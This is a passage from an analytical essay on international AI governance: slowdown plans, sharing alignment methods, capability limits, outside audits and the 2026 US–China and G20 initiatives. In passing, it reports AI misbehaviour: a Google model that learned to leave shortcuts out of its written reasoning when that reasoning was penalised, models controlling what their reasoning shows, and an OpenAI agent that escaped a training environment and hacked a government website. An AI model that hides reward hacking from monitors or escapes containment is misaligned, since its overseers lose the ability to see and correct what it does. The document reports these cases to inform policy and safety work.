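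Algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would keep publishing methods that governments judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately start using all of these methods. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips, more of them could attempt this, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

#### When the objection is decisive

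Forethought points out that the overhang matters less to people who already expect a catastrophe. Suppose racing now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, a slowdown that holds carries 15%, and one that collapses carries 80%. The slowdown is then safer if its chance of collapse is below about 54%. If racing carried only a 20% risk, that chance would have to be below 8%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates about a 50% chance that a slowdown collapses or seriously decays within ten years. Someone who thinks the present race is only moderately dangerous therefore has good reason to reject a plan that builds up so many chips.

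Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. But if the intelligence explosion would take two weeks, a few days' delay in noticing a violation might be too long, and the cheating country could copy its model and algorithms elsewhere before the attack. Its rival would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, so leaders might well hesitate. As one possible solution, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. People would then have to trust AI with an irreversible military decision, perhaps before researchers had solved alignment.

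#### Replies to the objection

One reader replying to Forethought argued that more chips cannot turn a year of progress into a day. If an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. Even if only a tenth of the work could not be sped up, progress could be at most ten times as fast, and a year of progress would take at least five weeks. That would be very little time for safety work, but enough for inspectors to notice and for governments to respond.

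Another reader suggested that verifying compute well enough would solve most of the difficulties in destroying it. Verification would help detect a violation, but it would not make a government willing to destroy its own economy along with its rival's.

Forethought's alternative is to stop the growth in chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Much less would then build up. Governments could also change course more easily, because they could add chips later if software progress proved too hard to control, but would strongly resist destroying chips they already had. Forethought leans towards starting this way, though it is unsure which approach is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

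The alternative has drawbacks for alignment. With fewer chips, developers would be more tempted to use efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can read. Better software also leaks more easily to secret projects. A reader replying to Forethought added that software progress is harder to predict, because one discovery could produce a system that learns from far less data. Governments would also have to agree on which research to allow.

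A coalition could instead limit both chips and software. That would leave the smallest overhang, but AI capability would hardly rise, so researchers would have to do most of their work on today's models, as they would in a halt.

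## Whether safety research would be used

A good alignment method protects people only if developers use it. A single uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everyone, so every developer capable of building superintelligence has to learn of the method, accept its drawbacks and wait to build until the method works.

### Giving methods away

Rendall and colleagues argue that states have good reason to share any alignment solutions they find, even during a race, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Rendall and colleagues add that sharing alignment methods would signal a wish to avoid a race, and they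 expect other states to adopt methods that work.

Some alignment methods make AI more capable, whereas the locks did not make a weapon more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique in 2017, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A country that gave a rival a method like this would also help it catch up.

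Suppose a state has a 70% chance of building superintelligence before its rival. It values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. It has found a method that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10% for whichever state uses it. The state's expected value is 71.4 if it uses the method but keeps it secret, and 73.8 if it also shares it. But if sharing the method raises the rival's chance of winning from 30% to more than about 34%, the state does better by keeping it secret.

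A coalition could make states more willing to share safety research by making them less afraid of losing the race. If security guarantees and shared benefits raised the value a state places on its rival's safe victory from 40 to 80, the state would gain by sharing unless the rival's chance of winning rose above about 57%.

Countries also have to trust safety research from abroad before they will use it. After 2001, American officials considered offering weapon locks to Pakistan, but Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden kill switch. A finished AI system for monitoring other AI systems would raise the same suspicion. A published training method is easier to trust because foreign researchers can read it and try it on their own models.

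### Google's lesson about written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also been applied to the model's written reasoning, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

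Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. At the start, the model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took, and by the end this had risen to 36.4%. Terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning taught the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

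If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of cheating did, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Of the 100, 89 would have appeared in the model's reasoning, compared with 80 of the 126. Anyone relying on that reasoning would have seen a slight drop in shortcuts, while hidden ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

#### Turning the lesson into a rule

Suppose a coalition wanted to forbid developers in every member country from rewarding or penalising a model for its written reasoning. Google published its result, so developers could easily learn of it. But one small run is limited evidence, and some would want to repeat the experiment on larger models before accepting a permanent restriction. Under a halt, they would need an exemption for this.

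The rule would also have to cover mistakes. Google applied its penalty by accident, and several companies have reported unintentionally training on written reasoning, so a promise to avoid such training would not be enough. The coalition would also have to ban models whose reasoning nobody can read, or developers could use them to get round the rule.

Inspectors could not enforce such a rule by counting chips, because the number of chips used in a training run does not show what the run rewards. Somebody would have to read the training code. Plan A's total research transparency would let foreign researchers do this, while a less open coalition would need each company to admit auditors whom the other members trusted. If the researchers or auditors found a violation, a national regulator would have to keep the model out of use until the company had retrained it, even if a foreign competitor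 was about to release a better one.

Even if every member of the coalition complied perfectly, this would only preserve a way of seeing the problem. Developers would still have to stop the shortcuts that Google's model mentioned, and at the start it hid about one in nine. Some models can also control what their written reasoning shows. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the test did not yet exist. The coalition would have to update its rules as researchers learned more, and its members might disagree about the changes.

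### Who decides when development continues

Plan A has no council like the one in MIRI's treaty to decide when development may continue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes AI work visible and gives each country a way to destroy the other's data centres, but does not say how the two should settle disputes before either does so.

The critic cites an example from the plan's own story, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release in 2031. American regulators want to ban it because companies establish that a model is safe by studying it before release, and this kind of model could change afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. More generally, the plan predicts that governments will ban whatever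 most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

International agreements are normally meant to make countries rely less on threats, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was designed to do. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without a system like this. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but the warning of an AI disaster would probably come from experts who disagreed with one another. A government might also destroy the data centres for unrelated reasons, for example because its rival's economy depended on them more than its own did.

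A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that open research and case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present situation even without one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, and suspected that China would reject any procedure the United States accepted.

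The reply is right about the present, when a single company can decide to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues call the danger of this the "unilateralist's curse": even if everyone tries to act responsibly, the least cautious actor determines what happens. To see how much the decision rule matters, suppose five governments review a new AI system. Each has a 10% chance of judging a dangerous system safe and a 10% chance of judging a safe one dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

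| Rule | Chance of approving a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one government can approve it** | 41% | 0.001% |
| **Three of the five must approve it** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **All five must approve it** | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote works well here, but the United States and China would have to let other countries outvote them. If only those two decided and both had to approve a system, they would approve 1% of dangerous systems and block 19% of safe ones. Blocking that many safe systems may be reasonable when approving a dangerous one could be irreversible. In practice, though, the governments' mistakes would not be independent, because they would all rely heavily on information from the same developer.

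### Measuring a limit

Governments could argue less about each system if they agreed on a numerical limit in advance. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

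OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It reported that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what happens when the rules are broken.

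The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

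A limit on a model's loss would cover progress from better algorithms, which a limit on compute does not. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone.

#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Developers can also shift the score by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards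 more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. Such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This is its most worrying drawback for alignment, because models learn to exploit their rewards during that training, as Google's model did.

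A treaty based on loss would face further problems. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores are falling but not the scores themselves. Governments would need a common test that used text no developer had trained on. They would also have to choose the limit without knowing what models that passed it could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

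Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than a single measure, but governments would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted. Pachocki also wanted to combine loss with other measurements, so the two companies' approaches overlap. A coalition could set a loss threshold as a simple warning and use the other measures to decide whether a developer may cross it.

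### What outsiders can judge today

Any such decision depends on whether outsiders can tell if a developer's safety claims are true. METR tested this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

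If a coalition allowed development to continue whenever outside experts judged the current risk to be low, Anthropic would have passed. But its next model could be capable enough that the main reason for that judgement no longer holds. A better rule would require evidence that the safeguards would still work on the next model. METR found no evidence that strong, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

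Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a foreign government that saw only the conclusions would struggle to judge whether they were sound.

For an earlier report on four companies, METR had to submit specific questions and could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. Auditors limited to specific questions can check for known mistakes, such as penalising written reasoning, but will probably miss new ones.

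In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see roughly what its internal risk teams see. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems. The companies that signed the White House Accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors. But if evaluators can only report their findings, the company still decides whether to act on them. To make the findings binding, each member of a coalition would need a regulator that could block a model's release and its use inside the company that built it.

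## Whether governments will join

Auditors' findings bind a company only if its government enforces them, and governments have reason to wait until their rivals enforce them too. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. The offer failed, though it went further than anything governments have yet proposed for AI.

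### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The officials and scientists who devised the idea doubted that inspectors could keep up with national programmes that were legal until the last step. If only the authority could enrich uranium, then any national enrichment plant would be proof of a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

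Baruch added that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would keep their vetoes. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the Americans scrap their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies had obtained American designs.

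The commission approved the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

Today's proposals avoid some of these problems. Plan A would have the United States and China raise their limits on AI together, so neither would have to disarm first. MIRI's treaty gives both countries the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, which makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce. The starting point is also more equal than in 1946, because China already has advanced AI and is only months behind the United States, though this helps only while the gap stays small.

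### The summits of 2023 to 2025

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Chinese officials attended both days of the summit. Britain's former prime minister Liz Truss had argued against expecting China to keep any promise made there, according to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation "appears to have waned".

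None of these meetings limited what anyone could build. The institutes were probably their most useful result, since inspectors need technical skill that governments lacked in 2023.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The documents of 2026 are easier to judge if we ask whether a government that wanted to race would have to do anything differently after accepting them.

#### The G20 ministers

Technology and trade ministers from the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Britain, met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. They agreed on a joint statement and a set of principles, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the statement, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. The principles repeat the sentence.

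The American hosts presented the result of the G20 meeting as a success for innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it gave entrepreneurs the confidence to invest. According to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), the ministers urged countries not to introduce rules that would hinder corporate innovation.

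China accepted the text, but its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, used the meeting to call for a global framework for governing AI and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also praised open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Plan A would ban new open-weight models from 2030, so China's support for global rules does not mean it wants the rules that supporters of a slowdown have in mind.

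G20 statements have no legal force, so a government that wanted to race could sign this one without changing anything. The sentence on sovereignty would not rule out a coalition like Plan A, in which each country regulates its own companies, but any government that dislikes common limits can now cite it against them.

#### The dialogue and the incident channel

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the title does not mean that the dialogue is specifically about superintelligence.

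A communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks. This would make a crisis less dangerous, but it wouldn't make either country slow its AI development. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

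Earlier talks are not encouraging. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official talks on AI and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. A dialogue could still become a place to negotiate limits, and MIRI's path to a treaty begins with similar steps.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

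The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Its signatories describe it as "morally binding", according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

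The accord does at least have deadlines. On 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anyone will soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors. But a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

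Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. The United States would then have a working system for inspecting its own companies, which every design for an agreement with China needs. But the accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become, and China has no right to see what the auditors find, so the accord by itself gives Beijing no evidence that American companies have slowed down.

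#### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement.

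These accounts are compatible but describe different things. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a cap on training. A commitment to human control of military decisions would leave companies free to build superintelligence for civilian use. The Chinese wording is the broadest, but neither country says it plans to lose control of AI, so both could carry on as before and claim to comply.

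In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. That agreement was firmer than the outcome of the later Shenzhen talks, which covered more topics but produced less in writing. In RAND's example with shared benefits, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too. Neither government published anything after Shenzhen that could justify that much confidence.

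#### The Qiushi essay

Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

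The *Qiushi* essay is not binding, but it may be better evidence about a future deal than the summit was. Party officials would be unlikely to let the journal print such a warning about advanced AI if the leadership thought it absurd. This suggests that Chinese leaders see some danger in the technology, though American sceptics often assume they see none. However, the essay is about global governance, and an alarming description of the danger supports China's case for giving the UN a larger role. The warning would be more convincing if China offered inspections or limits of its own.

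#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use the country's G20 presidency, which begins in 2027, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

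The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers disclose risks to governments and the public and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

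For now this is only a request. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says that it "is not an agreed pact". The AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

The first guardrail could slow development a great deal if governments took it literally. Nobody can yet guarantee that people would notice and correct a misaligned superintelligence, so developers would have to stop before building one. But the text doesn't specify a threshold at which they must stop or who would enforce it. Negotiators could easily reduce the guardrail to the phrase about human control that China has already used. The second and third guardrails are more modest and more practical, since a later agreement on limits would need both disclosure and outside checks.

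Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament. This follows the same logic as the AI race, with each government waiting for the others to act first. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate first and then invite China to match it. That would break the pattern, and Britain could do the same on a smaller scale.

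### Whether Britain needs both superpowers

Two Chatham House papers consider Britain's role. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) observes that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and says that Britain should help them do so. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) considers global guardrails against loss of control and says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

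The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Britain and other middle powers can train inspectors, agree on a format for reporting incidents and draft a treaty without anyone's permission, but they cannot slow the race on their own. By Forethought's figures, a limit that bound every country except the United States and China would cover only 12% of the world's AI compute. Adding the United States would raise this to 92%, but the US government would probably refuse to join unless China did too.

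Even testing depends partly on American goodwill. When Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models in June, it showed that it could also keep British experts from examining them. The G20 adds another difficulty because it works by consensus, so the United States or China can block any text. Taiwan and the Netherlands both matter for chips, but Taiwan has no seat and the Netherlands is a member only through the EU.

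Middle powers have made an arms agreement without the great powers before. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But Russia used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which it did not bind. A coalition to restrain AI would be under more strain, since its members would be giving up a technology that they expect outsiders to dominate.

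Middle powers are also divided. Brookings notes that France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, and that countries with no framework of their own still join American-led groups by default. A British-led group could give them such a framework. It would be most useful as preparation for a deal between the superpowers. Plans for middle powers to coerce the superpowers go far beyond what Britain has proposed.

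### Whether public opinion will push governments

Governments might move faster if voters demanded it. In the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak supported the institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing it.

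Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which in their model makes a halt more attractive. Their evidence includes a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 polls, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. Government action followed, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes.

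The argument has several weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and some of the steps it cites have since been reversed. Trump revoked Biden's order, and the American safety institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The polls also cannot show a trend, because they asked different questions in different years. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64% figure. But that is the May 2023 poll in which 61% saw risks to humanity, and people who see risks may still oppose a ban.

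The polls also leave out China, both as a rival and as a country whose leaders would have to agree. An American who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe may change their mind if they hear that China will keep developing it. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence for the argument than any American poll, because it comes from the other government that would have to sign.

A more basic problem is that the conclusion depends on everything else staying the same, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. The progress that frightens governments also convinces them that someone can win. In the researchers' model, if the winner takes everything, two equal states pause together once the harm from losing control reaches 0.76. Halving the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence raises that threshold to 1.59. Suppose that between 2023 and 2026 a government's estimate of the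 harm rose from 0.8 to 1.5 while its uncertainty halved. It would have been willing to pause in 2023 but would refuse in 2026, even though its estimate had nearly doubled.

Public pressure seems to have had some effect. Euronews linked the White House Accord to pressure from citizens and lawmakers around the world. But Trump responded with a voluntary agreement, which is about the least a government can do while appearing to act. Roussel and colleagues themselves point out that a ruling party considers the next election as well as the national interest. A slowdown would lower growth and share prices now, and voters would never see the disaster it prevented.

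### Whether a warning event would change this

An accident might do more than polls to persuade governments to join. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The paper does not welcome a crisis, but it recommends that governments prepare for one by having treaty texts ready and agreeing in advance on red lines for unacceptable risks. Chatham House adds that preparation would keep countries from being "locked out" of whatever order the crisis produced.

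Nuclear history supports the advice. The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents. They could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention addressed the failure that had embarrassed governments, but it did not close any reactors or limit any country's nuclear programme.

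The smaller AI incidents of 2026 have had similar results. In September, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, and the White House Accord followed within about a week. In November, attackers struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was unfinished. He responded with a review of every department's cyber defences and said the government would pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

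These are sensible reactions to hacking, but they don't restrict AI development. A government that suffers an AI-assisted attack may even want better AI for its own defence. Tan's warning about accidents also applies, since a state that blames a disaster on its rival's carelessness may speed up its own AI development. To lead to restraint, a warning event would probably have to look like a loss of control rather than an ordinary crime, and the governments concerned would have to agree on what had happened. The new incident channel could help them agree. There may also never be a warning event that is serious enough to change minds but small enough to survive.

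Time is also short. If G20 leaders agreed on the Manchester Compact towards the end of 2027, they would have about a year to turn its four guardrails into limits and inspections before the date by which Kokotajlo expects AI to have fully automated AI research.

### What each initiative offers

The opening section described five ways to make restraint more attractive to a state. The Baruch Plan included a version of all five. The agreements and proposals of 2026 include very little of any of them, and almost all of what they do include is assurance that rivals are holding back.

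| Initiative | Status | Shared benefits | Protection from a winner | Assurance | Penalties | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan (1946)** | Never adopted | Yes, peaceful atomic energy | Yes, but only after controls were working | Yes, inspections | Yes, with no veto | Yes, through the international authority |
| **G20 ministers' statement** | Agreed, not legally binding | No | No | No | No | No |
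| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | Announced | No | No | Slight, through news of incidents | No | No |
| **White House Accord** | Voluntary, for companies only | No | No | Not for other states, unless they can see the audits | No | No |
| **Shenzhen talks** | Spoken understanding, with differing accounts | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed | No | No | Yes, if members accept independent checks | No | No |
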